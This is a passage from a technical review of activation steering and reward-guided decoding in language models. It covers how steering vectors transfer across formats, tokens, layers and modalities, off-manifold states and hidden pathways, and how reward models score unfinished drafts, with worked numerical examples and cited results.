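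Some vectors transfer from multiple choice to free text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* applied three of the vectors from Panickssery and colleagues to open-ended questions on two Llama 2 models. Three AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample.

| Behaviour | Effect on multiple-choice answers | Effect on free text (points out of 10) |
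|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | clear increase | +1.60 |
| Refusal | clear increase | −0.13 (no clear change) |
| Sycophancy | no increase | +1.11 |

Multiple-choice results would have misled a developer about two of these three behaviours, in opposite directions.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) shows how a prompt's format can get into a vector. A "function vector" is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers choose heads that strongly affect the answer. To find them, they scramble the examples in a prompt, insert a head's output from the intact prompt, and measure how much this restores the right answer. For a "concept vector", they instead choose heads whose outputs are similar for prompts that share a concept, whether in English, another language or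 multiple-choice form.

In all four models, the two methods had none of their top five heads in common. For a given concept, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular.

To test steering, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts that mixed pairs of opposites with English-to-French translations, then a new word. For "salty", the unsteered model gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added vectors for "opposite" from prompts in three formats:

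| Format of the extraction prompts | Token the function vector raised most | Token the concept vector raised most |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French | the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts encoded how answers to those prompts begin. When formats matched, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors, so they are a reasonable choice for a developer who controls the format. Concept vectors are safer when the format may change.

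Two steering vectors can have a low cosine similarity and still act similarly. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they contained instructions, worked examples or a completed answer. Vectors built from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on the same multiple-choice test.

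The NormBank results suggest how two vectors that point in different directions can get similar scores. Suppose two vectors share one component with 15.4% of their squared length and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine is only 0.154, but if that component produces nearly all of the effect on the test, their scores will be nearly the same. They could still behave differently on free text, where the other 84.6% may matter. So neither a comparison of directions nor a single test can show that two vectors are interchangeable.

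Average results also hide many failures. Braun and colleagues found that steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Vectors worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in a similar direction. A developer can check this before steering by computing the cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. Widely scattered differences suggest that steering may be unreliable. Because the check uses only the original examples, which may agree partly because they share a format, good agreement is only weak evidence that the vector will work on a new format.

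### At one token or at every token

The simplest approach is to add the same vector at every token the model writes. Herbster and colleagues compare this with two more selective methods. Let ρ be the position of a token's hidden state along the steering direction, which has length 1, and let m be the threshold between dishonest and honest. If ρ is at or above m, both methods leave the token alone. Otherwise one method moves it to a fixed target s on the honest side, and the other reflects it across the threshold:

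push towards target = s − ρ  
push by reflection = 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 0, s = 2 and α = 1, the first formula pushes a token at −3 by 5, and the second, reflection, pushes it by 6. For a token at −0.1, barely on the dishonest side, the pushes are 2.1 and 0.2, so reflection changes borderline tokens only slightly.

Adding the same vector everywhere harmed general capabilities more than either selective method did and made the model repeat itself in multi-turn conversations. But the selective methods use a probe to choose where to steer, so a conversation that reverses the probe's scores would also make them steer the wrong tokens.

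The best push may also differ in direction from token to token. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compute a separate push for each token from its hidden state and a written description of the target concept. The average cosine between pushes at different tokens was 0.294, compared with 1 for a fixed vector. Pushes were more similar within the prompt and within the response than between the two, which suggests that a vector suited to the prompt may not suit the response.

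On a benchmark that scores concept, instruction-following and fluency together from 0 to 2, the network reached 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B for concepts it had not seen in training. Prompting scored 0.762, and a difference-of-means vector scored 0.178 even though it could use examples of the tested concept. Varying the push between tokens may account for only part of this gap, because the network also had nearly 100 million trained parameters and moved each state in several steps. The paper tested no variant that forced the push to be the same at every token.

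A different way to limit side effects is to steer very few tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, add a vector at the last token of the prompt, sometimes continue for a few more tokens, and then stop. The model can still be influenced afterwards because later tokens read the altered state through attention, which takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. If aᵢ is the weight on token i, then adding a vector at strength λ to every token in a set S has roughly the same immediate effect on that average as adding it to token j alone at strength

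β = λ × (Σ aᵢ over i in S) / aⱼ

For 128 equally weighted tokens and λ = 0.1, β is 12.8. If token j receives half of the total weight, β is 0.2. The formula assumes that the vector doesn't change the attention weights, an assumption that becomes less plausible as the strength rises.

Zhu and Zhu tested four models on refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting a final answer, boxed and plain. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and reduced accuracy on general questions or maths by less, though steering throughout sometimes gave stronger control. An ordinary prompt did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, so it makes sense to try one first. Steering worked better than prompting for refusals and for plain answers, where the model had to stop boxing answers as it usually does.

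These results all come from models that generate text from left to right. A later section covers text diffusion models, which revise many positions at once.

### Steering over long answers

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) repeatedly steered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to double-check its work less often. It found that the effect neither faded nor built up enough to make the text break down.

Vitenko's vector comes from an unusual source, a pair of models that translate between hidden states and text. One model describes a hidden state in words, including what the text will probably say next. The other turns a description back into a hidden state. Vitenko took 35 paragraph breaks in a single solution where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each one, he edited the description to predict an ordinary next step, and took the difference between the states rebuilt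 from the new and old descriptions. He averaged these differences into a vector v of length 1, then added it at paragraph breaks in new solutions, in proportion to the length of the current state:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

On the full GSM8K test of grade-school maths problems, this cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

To check for fading, Vitenko steered answers to 120 mostly easy questions with a similar vector built from 297 solutions, and counted how many paragraphs expressed doubt:

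| Position of the paragraph | No steering | Steering | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 16th–20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Vitenko then tested whether the effects of steering build up, since the altered states stay in the model's memory and can affect every later token. He reran the model on the same text of 789 steered answers, with and without the vector. The vector strongly changed the probability of the token right after each steered break, but 99.1% of all other tokens changed in probability by less than 20%.

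Each addition therefore acted almost entirely on the next token, and the later text followed from what the model had just written. This may also explain how steering a single token can have a lasting effect, though Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the influence persists in the altered states or passes through the generated text. In one of their examples, the model writes "Sorry" and continues to refuse, as it might after any text that began that way. The formatting results are harder to explain this way because the model reasons at length before answering. Repeating Vitenko's test on those answers could show whether the altered states still affect them.

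If the generated text carries the effect of steering forward to later tokens, the number of tokens to steer depends on how often the relevant choice comes up. For refusal, steering once at the start may be enough. A reasoning model can either double-check or continue at every paragraph break, so steering that behavior may mean adding the vector at each one.

Steering can have a lasting effect and still make answers worse. On competition problems, where double-checking is more useful, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every model size. The measure of doubt also counts only English words, so it may have missed some doubt expressed in Chinese. The 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to those problems.

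### From text to images

Many models that read images start as text models. Developers add an image encoder, which turns a picture into extra tokens, and then train the combined model further. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering vectors from the original text model still work after this training.

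One demonstration added a vector for "red", derived from text alone, to a model's image tokens for a yellow-orange square. As the vector's strength increased, the model's most likely answer moved from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

For a harder test, they collected sentences containing words that express spatial relations. The vector was the average hidden state at those words minus the average at other words in the same sentences. The table gives the models' accuracy on questions about where objects are in a picture:

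| Model | No steering | Added at text tokens | Added at image tokens | Added at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

All these figures are multiples of 1/150, so the test probably had 150 questions and the largest gain was 11 questions. The gains at text tokens appear in all three models, so they are less likely to be due to chance. By comparison, the best of 30 prompts changed accuracy by at most two points, and lowered it for two of the models. A similar vector for counting raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points, or four questions.

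The results suggest that further training on images left the text model's directions largely usable. The vector came from text tokens, and for spatial questions it helped more when added at text tokens than at image tokens. For counting questions, adding it at image tokens helped more, but by three questions at most.

### What the successful cases share

Several of these vectors worked on material quite unlike their fit examples when they were added at points similar to those they were extracted from. Vitenko extracted and added his vector at paragraph breaks. In a smaller test, a vector built from eight breaks in one grade-school solution cut immediate doubt on 14 competition-level examples from 88.4% to 6.2%. Herbster and colleagues averaged activations over responses and added their vector during responses. Function vectors also had their largest effects when the format matched that of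 their fit examples.

However, extracting and adding a vector at the same position is neither necessary nor sufficient for steering to work. Vectors extracted from answer letters increased hallucination and sycophancy in free text, where no letters appear. The NormBank vectors that followed the wrong letters were extracted from the same token where the researchers added them. They failed because the contrasted examples tied each label to a letter.

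The more reliable vectors came from contrasts that separated the concept from the format, either by averaging over several answer codes or by choosing heads that respond similarly across several formats. VERS is a partial exception because its edits all used one fixed sentence. Five rewordings of that sentence gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754, while changing the source solutions kept it at 0.93 or higher. Varying the wording may therefore improve a vector more than adding examples, much as the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of facts for lie probes.

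None of these studies tested combinations of several extraction and injection positions and judged the results on free text. A developer can do this on a small scale by extracting one vector just before the answer and another averaged over responses, then adding each in separate runs, either at the last prompt token only or throughout the response. Adding a random vector of the same length at each position would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

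## Allowing for the changes that steering itself causes

Developers often steer at several layers at once, using vectors they computed on the unsteered model. But steering at an early layer changes the states that every later layer receives, so the vectors for those layers may be the wrong size or point in the wrong direction.

Suppose the states at layer 2 average 0 along one direction on the texts a developer wants to change, and 4 on texts that show the target behaviour. The steering vector computed on the unsteered model is then 4. But the developer also steers at layer 1, which alone raises the layer 2 average from 0 to 3, so adding the original vector raises it to 7. If the developer recomputes the vector with the layer 1 steering in place, it is 4 − 3 = 1, and adding it gives the intended average of 4.

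This correction works only if the target stays at 4, so the developer has to run the texts to be changed through the steered model and compare them with target texts run through the unsteered one. If both sets go through the steered model, their averages become 3 and 7. The difference is still 4, because subtracting one mean from the other cancels any push that both sets share, and adding it to 3 still gives 7.

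### How a push travels through later layers

In a real model, the push from a steering vector can change direction in later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning on maths problems, one layer per run, and measured how each vector changed the states at later layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the push at the next layer had almost the same direction at every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average push. In the layers after that, the direction varied more between tokens, though the similarity to the average stayed above 0.3. The pushes also became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those later layers.

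Recomputing a steering vector can undo an earlier push. Suppose the target shift at layer 2 is 4 units, and the first push arrives there as 3 units in a perpendicular direction. The recomputed vector is 4 units along the target direction and −3 along the other, so it cancels the first push. This is correct if the aim is to match the average target state, but it may remove the change that made the first vector useful.

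The benefits of steering at different layers also overlap. Steering with a vector at a single layer raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to as much as 40.1%, while vectors trained together at all 28 layers raised it to 42.9%. Vectors at two layers near the end did much worse than those at neighbouring layers, reaching about 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step in a later layer.

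The change that steering makes to a model's internal states also reaches probes at later layers. *Curveball Steering* (2026), which proposes a nonlinear steering method, measures success partly with a linear classifier applied to steered states at the last layer. If part of the change remains at that layer, it can raise the classifier's score without changing the text, so someone also has to judge the text.

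### Estimating one layer at a time

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, introduced a method that accounts for earlier interventions. To make a model less toxic, it works as follows:

1. Run toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and average the activations at the first steered layer over each sentence's tokens.
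2. For each number a in the activations, fit a map ωa + β that turns the toxic values into something like the non-toxic ones. With ω fixed at 1, this is the usual difference of means.
3. Switch on these maps, run the model again and collect the activations at the next layer.
4. Fit that layer's maps, and continue to the last steered layer.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues compared this sequential procedure with fitting every layer on the untouched model. In one setting on Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell from 4.08% without steering to 0.62% with all layers fit at once and 0.54% with sequential fitting. Across two models and two measures of toxicity, sequential fitting reduced toxicity more in 11 of 12 comparisons, but no difference exceeded the larger of the two error margins. Sequential fitting also made the models slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text in all six settings, so its lower toxicity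 may only reflect slightly stronger steering. If fitting all the layers at once had caused overshoot, it would have had the stronger effects instead.

The difference may be small because the paper's formal definition passes both the toxic and the non-toxic examples through the earlier maps, so a push common to both sets cancels, as in the example above. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the same procedure but applies the earlier steering to the source examples, which here are the toxic ones. A developer who uses sequential estimation should check which version the code implements.

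*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with difference-of-means vectors at two or three layers. The method ranks layers by how widely the differences between paired examples are scattered. The simultaneous version chooses the layers and computes the vectors in one pass through the unsteered model. The sequential version adds one vector, reruns all the examples through the steered model, and recomputes the vectors and the ranking before choosing the next layer.

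They tested five models on six personality traits and measured the probability of the answer that fits the trait. The sequential regime scored lower in 17 of 20 comparisons between versions of their method, and the average drop across all 20 was about half a point. The only drops of more than one point were 2.4 and 4.3 points, both for Llama-3B with three layers. When an older method, LayerNavigator, chose the layers, the sequential regime scored higher in six of ten comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.1 points.

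These results give little reason to run the extra passes when steering at two or three layers. They don't show that overshoot is harmless, because both halves of each pair went through the steered model, which hides any shift that steering causes in both. The sequential regime could also choose different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recomputing the vectors.

### Training all the layers together

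Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, keep the target fixed. Their method, LinEAS, runs the toxic sentences through the model with every map switched on and the non-toxic ones through the untouched model. At each layer, it sorts the two sets of values for each number in the activations and compares the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. The loss is the sum over layers

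loss = Σ distance(steered toxic states, untouched non-toxic states)

and training adjusts all the maps at once to reduce it.

In the one-dimensional example, sequential estimation with a fixed target is already exact, so joint training can't improve on it. Joint training helps when simple maps can't match the target perfectly, or when the developer wants to steer in fewer places. For example, making the first push a third stronger would produce the full 4 at layer 2 without a second vector, but it would overshoot at layer 1. Joint training can take both effects into account, while a sequential procedure never goes back to adjust layer 1.

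LinEAS cut toxicity on Gemma-2-2B by a factor of 5.5 using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues attribute the poorer generalisation of earlier methods to layer-by-layer fitting. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because they used the best type of layer for each method, and the best type for LinEAS differed from the best type for its predecessor.

### How strong steering leaves the region of natural states

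Adding a steering vector at even one layer can give later layers a state unlike any they usually receive. Researchers often describe a model's unsteered states as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the state it changes. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length turns the state by 45° and makes it 41% longer.

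Steering a state to a point that no prompt produces is not always a problem. How far the state moves, and in what direction, matters more. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites a result that steering almost surely moves a state to such a point. But the set of possible prompts is countable and the space of states is continuous, so even a tiny, harmless push would almost surely do the same.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) model how the damage grows with steering strength in *Why Steering Works*. For each question, they take one answer that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. They define preference as the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and utility as the log odds of the sum of those probabilities. Utility is meant to capture whether the model can still do the task.

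Their model assumes that later layers can process a state less reliably the further it is from the manifold. The average reliability at strength m, which they call validity, runs from 0 to 1. For positive m it is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered state is back on the manifold, L₊ sets how far the strength can move from m₊ before validity drops much, and p₊ sets how steeply it falls after that. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The two outcomes are then

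preference = (αm + β) D(m) + b

utility = β′ D′(m) + b′

where α measures how well the vector lines up with the preference direction, β is the unsteered state's position along that direction, and b and b′ are constant offsets. Utility has its own decay curve D′ and scale β′. It has no term that grows with m, because the model assumes that the vector doesn't directly push utility up or down.

Suppose m₊ = 0, L₊ = 4, α = 1 and β = b = 0. The outcome at high strength depends on p₊:

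| Strength m | Validity, p₊ = 1 | Preference, p₊ = 1 | Validity, p₊ = 0.5 | Preference, p₊ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.94 |

With p₊ = 1, too much steering weakens the preference it was meant to strengthen. With p₊ = 0.5, preference levels off just below 2 while validity keeps falling. Xu and colleagues also saw preference level off in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. It rose almost linearly and then flattened, while utility peaked near zero steering strength and declined on both sides. Fine-tuning the weights by varying amounts gave similar curves.

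The equations fit the measured curves with R² above 0.95 in most settings. This fit gives only limited support to the manifold explanation, because the curves are smooth and the preference equation has up to nine adjustable constants. Xu and colleagues inferred validity from the outputs and did not measure any state's distance from the manifold. Their measure of utility counts only two specific answers, so it falls if the steered model writes an equally good answer in other words.

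### Dormant pathways

Later layers may also process an unnatural state without any visible trouble, but by a route that natural states never use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct a small example. A state has four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and the next layer computes

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

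u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if any of the three is above zero. The difference between the average A state and the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
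| First B state after steering | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |

Steering produces the intended answer, but only through u₃, which is zero for every natural state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

The pathway can cause a different behaviour in another context. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a number c that depends on the context. The final scores are u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ for A, 0.25 for B and u₃ + c − 1 for C, with ties going to A. The steered state gives A when c is at most 0.75 and C when c is higher. No unsteered state gives C unless c exceeds 1.25. A developer who tests the vector only where c is at most 0.75 will see it work every time, but at c = 1 it will produce the unintended answer C.

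Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it makes no difference to what follows. In the simplest case, adding a change v leaves the next layer's output the same because Wv = 0, where W is that layer's weight matrix. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or leaves a dormant change that alters behaviour only in some contexts. Which label applies also depends on the purpose. A hidden pathway invalidates a researcher's claim that the steering vector shows how the model normally decides. For an operator who only wants the model to give answer A, the pathway matters if it fails to produce A in some context where the model will be used.

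Pulling steered states back towards natural ones doesn't always preserve the effect. In the example, the closest mixture of the two natural A states is their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero there, so the network outputs B. An average of natural states can be unnatural, and a difference-of-means vector points towards such an average.

### Following the curve

The same problem occurs in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the states for answers from Monday to Sunday form a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would lie 0.22 from the centre, in a region that no day occupies.

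Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, propose moving along the curve instead. They average the states for each answer, fit a smooth curve through the averages and replace the model's state with successive points on it. With s(u) for the point at position u along the curve, and start and end states h₀ = s(u₀) and h₁ = s(u₁), the two paths are

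linear steering: (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

manifold steering: s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

as t goes from 0 to 1. On the way from Monday to Thursday, manifold steering made Tuesday and then Wednesday the likeliest answer. Linear steering made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes favoured words that aren't days at all.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fit another curve through the model's natural output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it:

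| Task | Linear steering | Manifold steering |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Manifold steering also gave smoother transitions on two artificial maps, a grid and a cylinder, that the model learned from its prompt. In a small video model of a car climbing a hill, linear steering blurred the car at intermediate positions, while manifold steering moved it smoothly.

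However, both paths start and end at the same natural states, so a developer who wants the model to answer "Thursday" can insert the Thursday state directly. The curve helps only with the values in between. All the language tasks also have a known structure and one-token answers. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and longer outputs to future work, so the method is unproven for most of the behaviours developers want to steer. A follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), learns the manifold without labels, which would help with concepts that have no obvious order.

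### Control or only fluent text?

Steering can change behaviour in the intended direction even when the resulting state is unnatural. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. For every type, stronger steering made the questions match the type better, even as fluency and formatting got worse. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), safeguards meant to keep states near natural ones made the text more fluent while the steering stayed the same. Both results suggest that staying near natural states mainly protects the quality of the text.

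Other results suggest that allowing for the changes steering causes also helps with control. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* uses a model trained on natural activations to correct steered ones. On Llama 8B, this improved the trade-off between expressing a concept and writing fluently. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a network whose later layers can discard unnatural parts of a steered state. Its highest concept score was about 0.23, against 0.18 for an ordinary network, and its fluency fell more slowly. But the two networks differ in design, so the higher score may not come from discarding those parts.

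The most direct evidence about new contexts comes from small artificial networks. Grant and colleagues fit interventions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Interventions that were further from natural states during fitting worked less well on the new classes, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. It is an open question whether this holds for steering vectors in large language models.

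I don't read this evidence as showing that naturalness is required, because an operator who needs one fixed behaviour in familiar contexts can probably do without it.

Unnatural states are most likely to cause trouble at intermediate degrees of a behaviour and in unfamiliar contexts. Fluent text does not rule out such trouble, because a hidden pathway can produce a well-formed answer.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes two controls that help show whether a vector depends on unnatural states. The first applies the vector at the size of the natural difference in internal states between matched prompts. The second inserts the state that the model computes when the prompt itself calls for the behaviour. If the inserted state works but the vector works only at several times the natural size, the developer should test the vector in many more contexts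 before using it.

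## Scoring and steering unfinished text and noisy samples

To influence a text or picture while a model is still producing it, a developer has to score or steer unfinished output, usually with a signal fit on finished answers or clean pictures. The mismatch between the states the signal was fit on and the states it is used on is largest early in generation, when there is most left to influence.

### Guiding text token by token

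A reward model can guide a language model without any further training of the language model. At each step, the language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The developer appends each of the likeliest candidates to the draft, scores each extended draft with the reward model, and picks the next token according to

P(token) ∝ π(token | draft) × exp( β r(draft + token) )

where π is the language model's own probability, r is the reward score and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the drafts they lead to score 0 and 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, so the second candidate's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64.

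ARGS (Khanov et al., 2024) scores unfinished answers with an ordinary reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers only. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid et al., 2024) proves that such a model can give an unfinished answer any score, because the loss depends only on the scores of finished ones.

Their example is a reward model that scores every finished answer correctly and every unfinished one 0. Its loss is as low as possible. But when a developer uses it for guidance, it multiplies every candidate's probability by exp(0) = 1, so guidance doesn't change what the language model writes until the last token, when there is almost nothing left to choose.

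Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model on beginnings as well. For each length i, they add the loss

−log σ( r(first i tokens of the chosen answer) − r(first i tokens of the rejected answer) )

The beginning of each answer gets the same label as the full answer. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good answer can start badly. But with enough data and a flexible enough model, the gap between the scores of two beginnings converges to a value that reflects how often, in the preference data, answers that start the first way are preferred to answers that start the second way.

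GPT-2 large wrote summaries of Reddit posts, and a separate reward model scored the finished summaries. The average reward was −0.11 without guidance, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.36 with guidance from the reward model trained on beginnings. ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token, while the 2.36 result came from sampling tokens. When Rashid and colleagues used their own reward model but always took the highest-scoring token, the average was 2.06. Each average covers 100 summaries and has a standard error of about 0.2, so the 0.49 gap between this version and ARGS is suggestive but not firm.

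The gains on other tasks were smaller or less certain. In dialogue, the reward was −0.88 for the new method and −0.97 for ARGS, but it was −0.97 for both when they took the highest-scoring token. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, and the new method raised it to 33.2, but the error margins were about 3.5 points. On summaries, the new method's reward rose from 1.64, close to that of ARGS, to 2.32 when the training data included 1.5 beginnings for every full answer in the dataset instead of one.

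### Arbitrary in theory, informative in practice

The theorem shows that the scores of unfinished answers can be arbitrary, but not that they are. ARGS raised the average reward on summaries from −0.11 to 1.57, which would be very unlikely if guidance had only started at the last token.

The proof assumes that training could set the score of each draft independently. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, so training on finished answers also affects the scores of drafts. If an insult lowers the score of a finished answer, it will probably also lower the score of a draft that contains it.

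*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the scores of unfinished answers track their final scores. Llama-3.1-8B answered 50 prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness in blocks of 32 tokens, and an ordinary preference reward model scored the answer after each block. The correlation with the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. This means the early scores put a random pair of answers in the same order as the final scores about 71% of the time after one block and 92% after three.

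The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because the answers were at most four blocks long, so a three-block draft contains most of the answer. The 0.51 is more useful for judging guidance, but it may be too high. As an earlier section explained, a reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, and any offset that a draft shares with its finished answer raises a correlation computed across prompts. Guidance compares only drafts for the same prompt, so the offset cancels.

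Even a rough early score can be useful. Quamar and colleagues generated several candidates for each block, kept the one whose draft scored highest and went on to the next block. On prompts from the same dataset, and with the same total computation, this beat picking the best of 30 finished answers on six of the eight models they tried. For Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the result to an unguided answer 76.0% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the best of 30. Generating more candidates for the early blocks than for the later ones improved results further on six of the eight models and beat the best of 30 on all eight. This is probably because candidates differ more at the start, so a score can do more good there even if it is less accurate. The variance of the candidates' scores fell by more than 75% between the first block and the fourth.

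Where one stops to score the draft matters too. A cut after a fixed number of tokens often falls in the middle of a phrase. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, instead cut where the language model becomes unsure of the next token, measured by the entropy

H = −Σ π(v | draft) log π(v | draft), summed over all tokens v

Language models tend to be confident within a phrase and less so at the start of a new one, so high entropy marks a natural boundary. On Llama-7B, an ordinary reward model ranked drafts more accurately when they were cut at these points rather than at fixed lengths, and its scores correlated more strongly with those of the finished answers. Choosing cuts this way takes little compute and brings the reward model's internal states closer to those it was fit on, since a draft that ends with a complete thought looks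 more like a finished answer.

Li and colleagues also compared ARGS with their own guidance method, which keeps or redraws one phrase at a time. On Llama-7B, ARGS raised the average reward from 5.80 to 7.85 and GPT-4's rating of the answers from 5.26 to 5.82 out of 10, while their method reached 8.30 and 6.28. On Mistral-7B, their method got a much higher reward than ARGS (12.49 compared with 8.85), but GPT-4 rated its answers only slightly higher (7.65 compared with 7.57). They used the same reward model for guidance and scoring, so a higher reward partly reflects answers that the model overrates.

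### What an unfinished answer's score should mean

Training on beginnings removes the arbitrariness but raises another problem, because the same beginning can have good and bad continuations. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to their own earlier method in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Suppose a dataset has four answers to one prompt. The best answer, A, beats B, which beats both C and D. A, C and D start with the same words, and B starts differently. The shared opening belongs to the winner in one of the three comparisons, so training on beginnings scores it 0.69 below B's opening (since σ(−0.69) ≈ 1/3). Guidance then pushes the language model away from the opening of the best answer.

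Another option is to have the language model complete each draft many times and train the score to match the average reward of the completions. Guidance with this score can also avoid the opening of the best answer. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so guidance favors the second opening, although the best answer starts with the first.

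The 2025 paper therefore proposes scoring a draft by its best possible continuation, which would give scores of 6 and 4 here. Searching every continuation is impossible, so training pushes each draft's score towards the highest score among the drafts that extend it by one token.

Whether the best continuation is the right target depends on how strong the guidance is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, with its usual penalty for moving away from the original model, aims for a distribution in which each finished answer's probability is multiplied by exp(βr) and then rescaled. To sample from that distribution one token at a time, one would have to score each draft as

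V(draft) = (1/β) log E[ exp( β r(finished answer) ) ]

where the average runs over the original model's own completions. When β is very small, V is close to the average reward, and when β is very large, it is close to the best one. For the risky opening above, V is 1.7 at β = 0.1 and 5.3 at β = 1, while the safe opening scores 4 at any β. Weak guidance should prefer the safe opening, because the later tokens will often go wrong anyway. Strong guidance can afford the risky one, because it will also steer the rest of the answer. The objection to averages is therefore sound for strong guidance but not in general.

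In practice, no one can compute V exactly, because the number of completions grows exponentially with length. Each method replaces it with something easier, and the results on summaries differ:

| How the method scores drafts | Average reward | Time for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 2 min |
| Ordinary reward model (ARGS) | 1.46 | 32 min |
| Reward model trained on beginnings | 1.56 | 31 min |
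| Average reward of completions | 1.15 | 29 min |
| Best continuation | 2.05 | 5 min |

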